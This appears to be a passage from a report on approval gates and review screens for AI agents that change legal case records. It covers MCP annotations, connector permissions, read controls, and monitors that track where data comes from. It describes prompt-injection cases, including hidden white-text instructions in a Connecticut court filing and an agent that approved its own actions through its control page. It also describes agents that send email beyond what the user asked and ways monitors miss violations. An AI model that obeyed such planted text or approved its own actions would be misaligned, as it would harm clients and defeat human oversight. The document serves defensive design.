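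Agents have no delete action because they rarely need one. They can archive an unwanted document with one person's approval, and a person can delete it later under the firm's retention rules. A duplicate that looks useless to an agent may be under a legal hold, and destroying it could lead to sanctions.

Under the Anthropic directory policy, software that transfers money can't be listed in Anthropic's public directory of connectors unless Anthropic agrees in writing. A firm can still build a private connector to its accounts, so it needs its own rule for client money.

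### When a review is worth its cost

Where the law doesn't require a person to decide, simple arithmetic can help determine which write actions need approval. Let p be the chance that a proposal is wrong, d the share of errors a reviewer catches, L the loss if an error gets through, and c the cost of one review.

Without a review, the average loss per proposal is p × L. With a review, it falls to p × (1 − d) × L, because the reviewer misses some errors, but the organisation also pays c. Review therefore saves money when:

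p × d × L > c

Suppose 2% of an agent's proposals are wrong (p = 0.02), a reviewer catches 70% of the errors (d = 0.7), and each review costs $2. All the numbers in this example are invented. If a mislabelled task costs $50 to sort out, reviewing it saves $0.70 on average, less than the cost of the review. If a missed deadline costs $20,000, reviewing a deadline change saves $280 on average. A review breaks even when the error it might catch would cost about $143.

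The result for deadlines barely depends on the exact numbers. Even if the reviewer caught only 1% of errors, each review would save $4. The result for tasks is less secure, because review would break even if the agent got 6% of them wrong.

A second approver can catch only the errors the first one missed. If the second also catches 70% of those, the extra review of a deadline saves $84 for another $2. But someone who knows that a colleague has already approved a change may check it less carefully. If the second approver catches only 5% of the remaining errors, the saving falls to $6. Checking a limitation date can also take a lawyer an hour, which costs far more than $2. Two approvers therefore make sense mainly when the possible loss is very large and the second person checks the change independently.

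The formula treats each review as independent, but approval fatigue can make reviewers miss more errors as they review more changes. For example, on a day with 95 task changes and 5 deadline changes, if reviewing the tasks lowers the reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 50%, the firm's expected loss from deadline errors rises by $400. The task reviews would also cost $190 and save less than $50.

Real values for p, d and L are harder to get. An organisation could estimate p by checking a random sample of the agent's proposals against the documents they are based on. L has to include harm to other people as well as to the organisation. A wrongful arrest may do a court little harm, but the person arrested may lose a job. The cost of review, c, should include the harm done by delay and by refusing correct changes.

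Some legal duties apply whatever result the formula gives. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, and California requires a personal check of citations, even for a one-page notice of a kind the agent has never got wrong. Lawyers must also keep client money safe, and they can't defend losing one client's money by showing that the average error did little harm. Where these duties apply, the organisation can use the formula to decide whether to add a second reviewer, but not to remove the first.

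### How software tells writes from reads

To apply these rules, software has to know what each tool does. MCP, the standard behind many connectors, lets developers attach labels called *annotations* to their tools. The protocol's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes four that bear on risk:

- `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing.
- `destructiveHint` marks a tool that may destroy or overwrite something, as opposed to only adding to it.
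- `idempotentHint` marks a tool that is safe to call again with the same arguments.
- `openWorldHint` marks a tool that deals with outside people or systems.

Software is supposed to treat a tool with no annotations as a potentially destructive write that reaches outside the system and isn't safe to repeat. However, many connectors come without annotations, and the programs that use these connectors vary in how strictly they follow the cautious defaults.

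The annotations are only the developer's description of the tool, so a dishonest developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Under the protocol, programs should therefore not trust annotations from an untrusted source. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a program could use a label that it couldn't trust. According to the blog, most programs still trust a connector because the user chose to install it.

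Even when accurate, the four tool annotations don't show whether an action has legal effect or who will rely on it. A tool that files a document with a court adds an entry and destroys nothing, so its developer could truthfully mark it as non-destructive. `openWorldHint` would show that the tool interacts with outside systems, but web search tools can have the same label.

They don't directly show whether someone can undo the action, either. MCP Blog (2026), an unofficial site, describes a proposed `reversibleHint` that would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently. That label would be hard to apply to a deadline, because the calendar entry is easy to correct only until the date has passed.

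Anthropic's checklist for connector developers requires separate tools for reading and writing. Claude can run tools annotated as read-only without asking each time, but it always asks before using one annotated as destructive. Developers often leave these annotations out, which Anthropic says accounts for 30% of connector rejections.

The checklist applies the destructive label to tools that "modify or delete data", so it is unclear whether the label covers tools that only create data. The MCP blog advises developers to mark such tools as non-destructive. A separate Anthropic policy partly fills this gap by requiring legal connectors to get explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action, but the developer must first recognise that an action is irreversible. Anthropic scans new connectors automatically, but its reviewers test every tool only in connectors selected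 for a further "Verified" review.

A law firm should therefore use annotations as a first sorting and keep its own list of what each tool is allowed to do.

### What the connectors can change

Connectors for similar legal products can differ greatly in what they let an agent do. Anthropic's *iManage Work* lists 14 tools for the document store, all of which search, retrieve or download. An agent connected only to those tools can't alter the files in iManage, so there are no writes to approve, though its reads might still need approval.

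Anthropic's *LawVu*, the listing for a matter tracker used by company legal departments, includes tools that create matters, contracts and tasks, and five that delete notes, messages or conversations. Under the table above, a legal department would block the five deletion tools and allow `create_task`. Some tools can't be classified by name alone. For example, `join_matter` might only add the user to a discussion, or it might change who can see a confidential file, so someone has to check what it does before classifying it.

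A developer can also leave risky tools out altogether, which is a stronger protection than an annotation because the agent can't call a tool that the connector doesn't have. The software company Oktopeak did this with its connector for Clio, which law firms use to manage their matters. According to the documentation for Oktopeak's *Clio MCP Server*, the connector can add tasks, notes and documents but can't create, edit or delete matters, contacts, calendar entries or billing records. Oktopeak calls this a deliberate choice for the first version.

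The tool list in the same documentation contradicts that description. Version 2.0.1 of Oktopeak's *Clio MCP Server* has tools called `create_matter`, `create_calendar_entry` and `log_time_entry`. It still has no tools for deleting Clio records, but nine of its 26 tools can change them. Version 1.0.1 had only 15 tools. A firm that approved the connector based on its safety description could therefore have an agent that opens new matters.

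Oktopeak advises firms to stay on a fixed version and check the changes before upgrading, which is good advice for any connector. A firm should also make the gate refuse any tool that isn't on its list, so that a tool added in an update stays blocked until someone classifies it. The choice of vendor also matters, because Composio's *Clio Manage (US) MCP server for AI agents and assistants* offers 93 tools for the same Clio software, including ones that create clients and generate invoices.

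The approval gate sometimes has to check a tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Oktopeak's `create_calendar_entry` takes a list of attendees and an option to email them. The agent is adding a private entry if the option is off, but if it's on, the agent may be telling a client or an opposing lawyer that a hearing is on 10 June. If that date is wrong, correcting the calendar won't stop them from relying on the email.

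Tasks have a similar problem. One of Oktopeak's suggested requests is to create a task "to file the motion by Friday". Clio would store this as a task, but the lawyer who receives it will treat it as a deadline. A firm could let an agent create tasks without approval only if they have no due date, and send the rest to a reviewer. Some harmless reminders would then need approval, but the rule is easy to enforce and doesn't require software to interpret the task.

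### Fixed rules and an AI judge

Another option is to let an AI model decide which actions need approval. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines a model's judgment with fixed rules. Its agents browse the web, run code and handle files, and every action passes through an "action guard" before it takes effect.

The developer first labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the guard asks the user to approve it. Scrolling down a page never is, so it goes ahead. Clicking a button may be irreversible, because a button can open a menu or buy a plane ticket. For actions labeled "maybe", a language model decides whether the user needs to approve the proposal.

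A model is useful here because no fixed list can cover every button on the web. Legal connectors usually have a limited set of named tools, so a firm can classify most of them in advance. But an agent that uses a court's e-filing website through a browser may file a document with an ordinary click. Under Magentic-UI's labels, the model would decide whether to ask a lawyer before that click. A firm could avoid this by leaving the e-filing site off the agent's list of permitted websites, since Magentic-UI asks the user before visiting any site not on the list.

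Mozannar and colleagues tested the prototype with 24 attack scenarios, including fake browser updates and *prompt injections* (text written so that an agent will treat it as instructions). None of the attacks worked with the normal safeguards on. When the researchers switched the safeguards off and used GPT-4o, some prompt injections succeeded. In one case, the agent logged in to its own control page to approve its own actions.

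The results support having safeguards, but they don't show how accurate the AI judge is. The normal version also asked users to approve plans, ran the agents in isolated containers and gave them a browser with no saved passwords. Any of these could have stopped an attack. Mozannar and colleagues don't report how often the judge let a dangerous action through or stopped a harmless one.

In a user study, 12 people used the prototype for everyday tasks such as ordering a pizza. Half thought it was unnecessary to approve each item added to a shopping basket, while several wanted to approve payments. These preferences fit the idea that reversible steps need less review, but the sample was small and none of the assigned tasks was legal work.

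AWS argues that a model should not make the final decision about risk if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent. A malicious email in a matter file could cause the agent to propose sharing a document and also cause the risk model to classify the sharing as routine. AWS recommends using fixed rules to make the final decision, and treating a model's assessment only as an extra input that is checked again under those rules.

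For legal records, the safest way to combine fixed rules with a model's judgment is to let the model add reviews but never remove them. If an agent proposes a note saying that the client has accepted a settlement, the fixed rule for notes would let it through, but a model could send it to a lawyer. If the model misses the note, the firm is no worse off than with the fixed rule alone. Because the model can't remove reviews, an argument hidden in an email can't stop a deadline from being reviewed.

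## Does reading the record need a gate?

A common rule lets AI agents read freely but requires approval for writes. AWS's baseline works this way, and Claude can run tools labelled read-only without asking each time. The rule suits most reads, but it fails when a read passes information to someone who shouldn't have it, when text in a document changes what the agent does next, or when opening a document has legal or financial effects, as it does in some court systems.

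Direct studies of requiring approval before an agent reads a record in legal work are lacking. The evidence on the legal effects of reading is strong because it comes from statutes and court manuals. The other evidence comes from one sanctions case, a vendor's documentation and an experiment on general-purpose agents.

### Why most reads should be free

Agents read far more often than they write. In the OmniaBench litigation task, the agent made several lookups and ran an integrity check to add one piece of evidence.

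Thomson Reuters' *HighQ MCP* describes a read-only connector to HighQ, a platform that holds law firms' matter files. In one suggested request, a user asks the agent to list every document uploaded to a matter's folder in the past week, with its size and who uploaded it. Thomson Reuters estimates that this takes a person 15 to 30 minutes and the agent a few seconds. If someone had to approve each file the agent opened, most of the time saved would be lost.

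The formula for write actions also supports letting the agent read without review. Suppose one read in 1,000 opens something the agent shouldn't see, a reviewer catches 70% of those mistakes, and each review costs $2. With these invented numbers, review is worth its cost only if a mistaken read costs more than about $2,860. Opening an unnecessary document in the same matter costs almost nothing, but opening a file the firm has promised to keep from the person asking could cost far more.

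Requiring permission to read the record could also make the agent's proposals worse. An agent that has to wait to open the judge's signed order may instead propose a deadline based on an email about the order.

### Who sees what the agent has read

Three kinds of legal material need protection even inside an organisation. *Privileged* material is confidential communication between lawyer and client, which the other side generally can't demand to see. *Sealed* material is material that a court has closed to the public. The third kind is material behind an *ethical wall*, which keeps certain lawyers in a firm away from a matter, often because one of them used to represent the other side. If the wall fails, a court may disqualify the whole firm from the case.

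A document system enforces a wall by refusing to open the file for the lawyers it excludes. An agent with wider access than its user can accidentally breach the wall. Suppose a firm gives its agent one account that can open every matter. A lawyer behind a wall asks what shipping disputes usually settle for, and the agent reads the walled file to answer. The lawyer never opened the file, and the document system records only that the agent read it.

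On most platforms, each user signs in to HighQ's connector, and the agent can read only what that user can. Thomson Reuters lists Microsoft Copilot Studio as an exception, because the connection there identifies the application instead of the person and so has no per-user permissions. A firm that tested its ethical walls in Claude would have to test them again before using the same connector in Copilot Studio.

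The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that every agent have its own identity. An agent can have its own identity and use the lawyer's permissions, because the identity is for recording who acted and the permissions determine what the agent can open. A connector can log that the agent opened a file on behalf of a particular lawyer and refuse any file that the lawyer couldn't open.

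User permissions protect less in a court, where clerks need to open sealed files to do their jobs. A clerk's agent could properly read a sealed motion and then name a confidential informant in the public docket entry it drafts.

### Two permitted reads and one permitted message

The same thing can happen in a law firm. In this invented example, a lawyer represents two restaurants, Alder and Birch, in separate disputes with the same landlord. Birch has already settled, and the terms are confidential. The firm lets its agent read any matter the user works on and send clients routine updates about their own cases.

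The lawyer asks the agent to send Alder an update with a realistic settlement estimate.

1. The agent reads Alder's file, which the lawyer is allowed to see.
2. It searches for similar disputes and reads Birch's settlement agreement, which the lawyer is also allowed to see.
3. It tells Alder that the landlord recently paid another tenant $180,000 over a similar claim. The firm's rules allow the message because it goes to a client about that client's own case.

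Alder now knows a confidential term of Birch's settlement and can probably guess which tenant it was. Every step passed the software's checks. An ethical wall wouldn't have helped, because the same lawyer properly works on both matters.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) explains failures like this with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the conditions for sharing it. The lawyer may receive Birch's figure but Alder may not, and the software checked each step separately without checking the whole path from Birch's file to Alder's inbox.

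Agents are unreliable at making this check themselves. When one message involved several flows of information, the agents in the experiments let permission for one flow carry over to another in up to 65% of cases. The experiments did not use law firms' files.

Limiting the agent to Alder's matter would have stopped the second step. A reviewer could also have caught the third step, but only if they knew that the $180,000 came from another client's file, and the message doesn't show that.

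### Hidden instructions in a court filing

The second exception is that a document can influence the agent that reads it. A language model receives its user's instructions and the document's text in a single stream, so it can mistake part of the document for an instruction, a weakness that prompt injections exploit.

*In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (Ward, 2026) describes an attempted prompt injection against a Connecticut court. Matthew Elliot, who was representing himself against New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion for default on 24 July 2026 that contained tiny white text on a white background. The text told any AI model processing the motion to agree with it and to help reverse a clerk's earlier denial.

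Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader found the text because he was reviewing the docket on paper and noticed odd white space. He ordered Elliot to explain himself and warned him about concealing text. Elliot hid more text in later filings, including one on the morning of the hearing. According to Above the Law, these additions were nonsense and a link to a *Nosferatu* video, and gave no further instructions to AI.

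Elliot said he was auditing the court to find out whether anyone read his filings, and that the later messages were a joke. The judge didn't find this credible. In his decision of 6 August, which Berman (2026) quotes at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, he compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, a message to the court that the other side can't see or answer. Connecticut's new AI rules require people to verify what AI produces but don't cover attempts to manipulate its input, so the judge relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its proceedings.

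He withdrew Elliot's permission to file electronically, so Elliot now has to bring paper copies to the clerk's office. Elliot can continue the case and can still use AI to prepare his filings if he verifies the output.

The hidden text didn't affect any court agent, and the judge found that it had no impact on any ruling. He used Google's Gemini to translate a foreign decision and Westlaw's AI features to check authorities, but he doesn't use AI to review filings. *Elliot* is therefore evidence that litigants will attempt prompt injection, but not that it works. It also can't show how common such attempts are, because unnoticed ones don't lead to published decisions.

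The foreign decision came from a Brazilian labour court, which had dealt with a similar attempt in May. Two lawyers had hidden text telling an AI to contest their petition only superficially. Bush and Gray report that the court fined them 10% of the claim and referred them for discipline. The lawyers may have been aiming at their opponent's software, since the defendant normally contests a petition, although American accounts describe the court's AI as the target.

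According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a person found the text in Connecticut and the court's AI tool found it in Brazil. A firm would lose the kind of chance discovery Judge Spader made if its agent read each new filing before any lawyer did. The judge warned lawyers that the risk extends to an opponent's document production, witness statements and expert reports, all of which a firm's agent might read in an ordinary week.

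### Why screening documents isn't enough

Software can look for hidden text by comparing the words visible on a page with the words it extracts from the file. Bush and Gray recommend this, but treat a mismatch only as a reason to look more closely, because scanned documents often have a legitimate invisible text layer.

A false statement in plain sight is harder to catch. For example, a letter from opposing counsel might say that both sides have agreed to move a deadline to 14 June. The agent should propose the change if that is true, but if it is false, the same proposal could cause the firm to miss the real deadline. The letter has no hidden text or suspicious wording to detect.

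Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this kind of problem with 4,200 pairs of professional emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, which in one of them falsely claimed that the assistant was authorised to act. One of these emails, from a contracts department, contains a draft supplier agreement and says that company policy has already authorised the assistant to reply. Two classifiers built to detect prompt injection could barely distinguish the false claims from the neutral emails, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

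The researchers also gave Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, a tool for sending email, along with a user request that only required reading, such as a request for a summary. It still sent a reply to 54% of the emails with false claims and 50% of the neutral ones, so the false claim made little difference. The larger problem was that the model did more than the user had asked. A version trained to resist prompt injection sent replies even more often, at least 85% of the time.

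Llama 3.3 is older than the models in current legal products, so those rates may not apply to them. And both versions sent nothing when the researchers tried 4,300 cruder injections that people had written for an earlier challenge. But the experiment is a good reason not to rely on an instruction to "summarise" as a safeguard. If a task only requires reading, the agent shouldn't have a tool for sending anything.

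Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can block every false claim without also blocking some true ones, because the agent can't verify the claims when it has to decide. This is a serious problem for an agent that acts alone, but less so for one that proposes changes to a case record, because a reviewer can check the docket or call opposing counsel before a deadline changes.

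### When opening a notice starts the clock

In Brazil, reading a court notice can have the legal effect of receiving it. Under Article 5 of Law 11.419/2006 (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 11.419, de 19 de dezembro de 2006*), service of an electronic notice is complete on the day the recipient opens its text. If the recipient opens it on a non-working day, service counts from the next working day. If nobody opens the notice within ten calendar days of sending, service is automatically complete at the end of that period.

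Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees court administration, has applied this rule to software. Under Article 20 of the CNJ's *Resolução No 455, de 27 de abril de 2022* (2022), service is complete, and any deadline opens, when the recipient accesses the content through the official portal or an automated connection. An agent that opens a notice using a company's credentials would therefore almost certainly complete service on the company.

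The rule applies only to summonses and to notices that the law requires a Brazilian court to give personally. For other notices, the time limit runs from publication in the national electronic court gazette, no matter who reads them.

The effect also depends on the type of document. According to the CNJ's guide to the counting rules, *Por dentro dos prazos processuais* (2025), the deadline for a personal notice starts running on the day someone opens it, and the deadline to answer a summons starts running on the fifth working day after someone confirms receipt.

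If an agent opens a personal notice immediately, the recipient therefore loses at most ten days. Confusion inside the firm could do more damage. The system now lists the notice as read, so a lawyer who sees it may assume that a colleague is handling it, while nobody is working to meet the deadline.

Even if a gate stops the agent from opening a Brazilian personal notice, the notice takes effect after ten days if no person opens it. A private company has three working days to confirm an electronic summons. If it doesn't, the court has to serve the summons another way, and the company must justify its silence or risk a fine. A gate for Brazilian notices therefore needs a time limit, and the request should go to a second person if the first doesn't respond.

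The official notice system already has a read gate. Its user manual, the CNJ's *Domicílio Judicial Eletrônico* (2025), describes a pop-up that asks users to confirm before opening a notice. Users cannot read a notice without acknowledging it, and the system records who opened it and when. The manual describes the pop-up only for the website, so a firm whose agent uses the automated connection should build its own confirmation step.

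The system also has separate permissions for listing notices and for opening them. The list shows the case number, the subject and the last day for acknowledging the notice. A firm could let its agent see the list and alert a lawyer to each new notice without permitting the agent to open any.

### The one free look

In US federal courts, opening the link in a filing notice can use up a free copy. When someone files a paper, the court emails the participants in the case a link to it. The link expires after its first use or after 15 days, whichever comes first, according to *Viewing a document filed in CM/ECF through the NEF*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. After that, the lawyer has to pay for the document through PACER. The charge is ten cents a page, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Illinois, so another look at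 a 20-page motion would cost $2.

Ordinary software caused this problem before AI agents did. Some antivirus programs opened the links in court emails to check that they were safe, which could use up the lawyer's free look. The Alabama Northern Bankruptcy Court's *NextGen Release 1.6 Free Look Confirmation Screen* (March 2022) announced an optional screen where users confirm before the system counts the look. Users switch it on in their account settings.

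The harm is much smaller than in Brazil, because service is generally complete on filing and opening the link doesn't start a deadline. A firm can deal with the cost by having its agent save the document to the matter file when the agent first opens it.

Confirmation screens may not stop an AI agent, though. An antivirus program only follows the link, but an agent that controls a browser can also read the question and click "yes". It can do the same with the pop-up in Brazil. If a firm wants a person to decide, it has to deny the agent's account permission to open the notice.

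### Controls on reading

Access limits that don't require human approval can provide most of the protection for reads. The basic rule is that an agent can open a file only if it belongs to the matter the agent is working on and the user could open it personally. The first condition would have protected Birch, and the second preserves ethical walls. As with write gates, the connector or database has to enforce both conditions.

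The limits should also cover search results and the agent's memory. A list of file names can reveal that the firm is advising on a takeover, even if the agent can't open the files. An agent that remembers the amount of Birch's settlement could later repeat it in Alder's matter, and blocking access to Birch's file wouldn't prevent this because the agent wouldn't need to read it again.

Firms have good reasons to search across matters. Thomson Reuters suggests asking for a summary of documents, tasks and recent activity across every HighQ site the user can access. Such a summary could help a lawyer plan the week's work, and it is low-risk if it goes only to that lawyer. A firm could allow these searches in a separate session where the agent has no tools for sending messages or writing to a matter. A search that opens the contents of another client's file should need approval.

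The table below applies these ideas to common reads. As with the treatments for write actions, the choices are judgments.

| Read | Main risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary document in the current matter | Little | Automatic, with a log entry |
| Privileged document in the current matter | The agent repeats it to an outsider | Automatic for staff on the matter; approval before anything based on it leaves the firm |
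| Document from the other side or a stranger | Hidden instructions or false claims | Automatic, with stricter review of later writes |
| File from another matter | Disclosure to the wrong client | One approver |
| File behind an ethical wall | Disqualification of the firm | Unavailable to anyone behind the wall |
| Sealed document | Disclosure to the public | One approver |
| List of Brazilian court notices | Little | Automatic |
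| Contents of a Brazilian summons or personal notice | Starts a deadline | A lawyer opens it |
| Link in a US federal court notice | Uses the free look | Automatic if the agent saves a copy |

A court that handles sealed files all day may find it unworkable to approve access to each document separately. It could instead approve access once per case and require a person to check any public entry the agent drafts from the sealed material.

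Access logs can't prevent a disclosure, but a firm can use them to find out which client it has to tell. Each entry should include the user, the agent, the file and the matter the agent was working on. The matter is easy to leave out, but without it, the agent's read of Birch's settlement would look like normal work by a lawyer on Birch's case. Thomson Reuters logs all AI-related activity through the HighQ connector and advises firms to review the logs periodically.

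Bush and Gray recommend assuming that some injections in outside material will succeed and limiting what they can do. The danger is greatest when an agent has access to sensitive data, reads untrusted content and can send information out, a combination security researchers call the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one part can prevent a serious leak. Bush and Gray cite EchoLeak, a 2025 incident in which a malicious email reportedly caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak data from connected services without anyone noticing.

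Legal agents easily end up with all three. They need the client's file and can hardly avoid reading what the other side sends, so the ability to send is the easiest of the three to remove. Once an agent has read outside material, the connector can block it from sending anything for the rest of the session unless a person approves the message. Any change to a deadline, a party or a file's access settings should also get a stricter review, with the approver checking the claim against a second source. For the letter about the 14 June deadline, that would mean looking for the court's order or calling opposing counsel.

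Applying the same rule to internal notes would create too much work, because almost every litigation session includes something from the other side. Notes can still be saved automatically, but the connector should use each note's source link to treat the note as outside material when another agent reads it. Otherwise, a false claim in an opponent's letter could become a trusted fact in the firm's file, much as a fictional case gained credibility in *Campos* by appearing in a court order.

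## What must the reviewer see?

People approve fewer bad proposals when they can see the original instruction, the exact change and the steps that led to it. In an experiment with 80 volunteers, a screen that showed all three and organised them around the result cut wrongful approvals from 55% to 24%. However, a typical decision took twice as long, and people refused a few more sound proposals.

The volunteers reviewed office tasks, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about legal records. Court filing manuals, a lost appeal and tests of automated checkers provide some of the missing evidence. Direct studies of review screens for case records are lacking, so designing one still requires judgment.

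### Four screens for the same decision

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and the only problem is the raw data the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

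A reviewer can recognise a *cumulative* violation only by connecting the action to earlier steps. Leaking Birch's settlement figure to Alder would be an example. A *local* violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the action itself.

Hossain and colleagues built four approval screens and assigned 20 volunteers to each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the proposals were sound and half broke the user's instruction. The tasks involved email, calendars, cloud documents and purchasing, and some took as many as 12 steps.

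In the table, the *unsafe approval rate* is the share of proposals that reviewers should have refused but approved. The *legitimate approval rate* is the share of sound proposals that they approved.

| Screen | What it shows | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
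| Detailed prompt | The exact arguments of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | The arguments, the original instruction and every earlier step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the result of approving | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence at all. The unsafe approval rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the plain prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger.

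The gain from organising the evidence is uncertain. After adjusting for the task, its length and differences between participants, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability of containing the true difference, if the statistical model is right) ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The ledger probably helped, but the data are compatible with no effect. A firm with a limited budget should therefore first show reviewers the instruction and the history, even as a plain list, and organise them later.

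The ledger did not help with every kind of violation. In the 12-step tasks, people approved 13 of 60 bad proposals with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the violation depended on a chain of several linked steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each screen. This may be because a single sentence about the result is too short to show how a figure passed through three documents. These groups are small and overlap.

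Under the Model Context Protocol specification, programs should show users a tool's inputs before calling it. A program that does only this shows reviewers roughly what the detailed prompt showed. With that prompt, the volunteers still approved 43% of the bad proposals.

### What the numbers mean when errors are rare

Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media and gave them no legal tasks. They also did not preregister their analysis (publish their plan before seeing the data), so they call it exploratory. A lawyer who knows the case might do better than these volunteers, or might do worse after a long day of approvals.

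The even split between sound and bad proposals is probably the least realistic part. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 2% are bad. At the rates in the table, reviewers with the plain prompt would approve 11 of the 20 bad proposals and refuse about 82 of the 980 sound ones. With the ledger, they would approve about 5 bad proposals and refuse about 139 sound ones. If every decision took the median time, the ledger would also add nearly five hours of work.

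Preventing six errors is easily worth it for court deadlines, but not for task reminders. The real rates would probably differ, because people who rarely see a bad proposal tend to stop looking for one.

Wrongly refusing a proposal also does more harm for some changes than for others. The agent can propose a client's new address again tomorrow, but if a clerk refuses a correct entry recalling a warrant, police may arrest someone on that warrant in the meantime. The screen should therefore let a reviewer approve, refuse, or ask for missing evidence.

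### When software finds the connection

The ledger's statement about the result is useful only if it is correct. The experiment with volunteers assumed that it was. In a working system, a separate program, the monitor, has to work out the result from a record of what the agent did.

Hossain and colleagues' monitor records the agent's tool calls directly and never relies on the agent's description of them. It also tracks where each file came from. If the agent reads three documents and then writes a fourth, the monitor treats the fourth as derived from all three, even if the agent copied from only one. This rule produces some false suspicions but makes the monitor less likely to lose track of confidential material.

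Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's instruction and returns one of three results: allowed, violation or unknown. It returns "unknown" when the record has a gap. Without that option, it would have to label the action as allowed or a violation even when evidence was missing.

The researchers tested the monitor without human reviewers, using two small language models as agents. In 120 runs per model, each containing an attack, the agents carried out a forbidden action 52 and 58 times. When the monitor blocked violations and unknowns, these counts fell to 6 and 7. Completions of sound tasks also fell slightly, from 104 to 100 out of 120 for one model and from 110 to 106 out of 120 for the other.

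In a separate check of 120 forbidden actions, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised false alerts on five of 120 sound actions. It detected 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones.

The researchers then removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered. Without the user's instruction, it caught 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and false alerts tripled. A general warning such as "this message contains client data" is therefore a poor substitute for the lawyer's restriction. Lawyers routinely send client data, so the warning would appear on nearly every message.

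When the monitor could see only part of the agent's activity, it caught 51 of 80. Blocking every unknown reduced the completion of sound tasks to 76.7%. Many law firms would probably face this problem, because an agent may work across a document store, an email account and a court website while the monitor covers only one. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknowns to a person and stating what evidence is missing. That suits legal work, because a lawyer can often get the missing evidence with a phone call.

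A wrong statement on the screen could also persuade the reviewer to stop checking. Hossain and colleagues did not test this but call for a study that shows people deliberately false or incomplete summaries.

### Four principles behind the ledger

The researchers designed the ledger around four principles, all of which carry over to case records.

The screen should quote the original instruction word for word because, in a law firm, the reviewer may not be the person who gave it. If a partner asked the agent to "add the new hearing date" and the agent also proposes to remove an old one, a paralegal reviewing the change needs to see the partner's words to notice that nobody asked for the removal. For a court entry, the text to quote is usually the judge's order.

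The screen should also show the exact action, taken from the tool call the software is holding for review. The agent might summarize a call as "a calendar update" when it also emails six people. If anything changes after the review, the software has to check again.

The software should then combine the action and its history into one statement of the result. On the ledger, the statement is that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the instruction. Leaving out a verdict seems wise for legal work, since a red or green label would encourage people to read the colour and skip the rest.

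Finally, the reviewer must be able to check every claim. Each part of the statement links to the recorded steps behind it, and any gaps in the record are shown. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) adds that a review screen should distinguish facts the software has verified from summaries the model has written. Both may look equally official, but only the verified facts are independent of the agent.

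### A review screen for a case record

The table below turns these principles into a screen for proposed changes to a case.

| On the screen | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| The original instruction, word for word | The agent did something nobody requested |
| The court, case number, parties and client | The change belongs in another case |
| The old and new value of every field that would change | The agent would overwrite a correct entry |
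| The source passage for each new value | The agent misread or invented the value |
| Docket entries later than the source | A later order replaced the value |
| Everyone who would receive a notice | An internal change would reach outsiders |
| Whether anyone can undo the change, who, and until when | The change needs more care than it appears to |
| What the agent could not check | A gap looks like a clean result |

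Case identity comes near the top because it is easy to get wrong without noticing. The federal e-filing system fills in the number of the last case the user worked on, according to the District Court of the Virgin Islands' *CM/ECF User Manual* (2026). An agent that handles several cases in one session could leave the old number in place. The screen should show the parties' names from the record of the case that would be changed, because names supplied by the agent would match the case it meant to change even when the number is wrong.

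Courts already let filers do a final review before they submit. The Second Circuit's *How to review an event once docketed* describes a review in which the filer sees the docket text, the filing party, the documents, the relief requested and the service details, and can open each part to correct it. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *NextGen CM/ECF & PACER User's Manual* tells filers to read the final text carefully before the last click.

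These screens show the exact action well, but not the evidence for it. A motion with a perfect docket entry may still rest on a misread order. The reviewer also has to open the document, because the file name doesn't show missing pages, illegible scans or incomplete signature blocks, all of which are on the pre-filing checklist of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia.

Reviewers need to see old and new values because the same tool call can have different effects in different places. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a standard command to clear out old build files. In one project the command deletes only those files, but in another, where someone has defined the command differently, it deletes the source code. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

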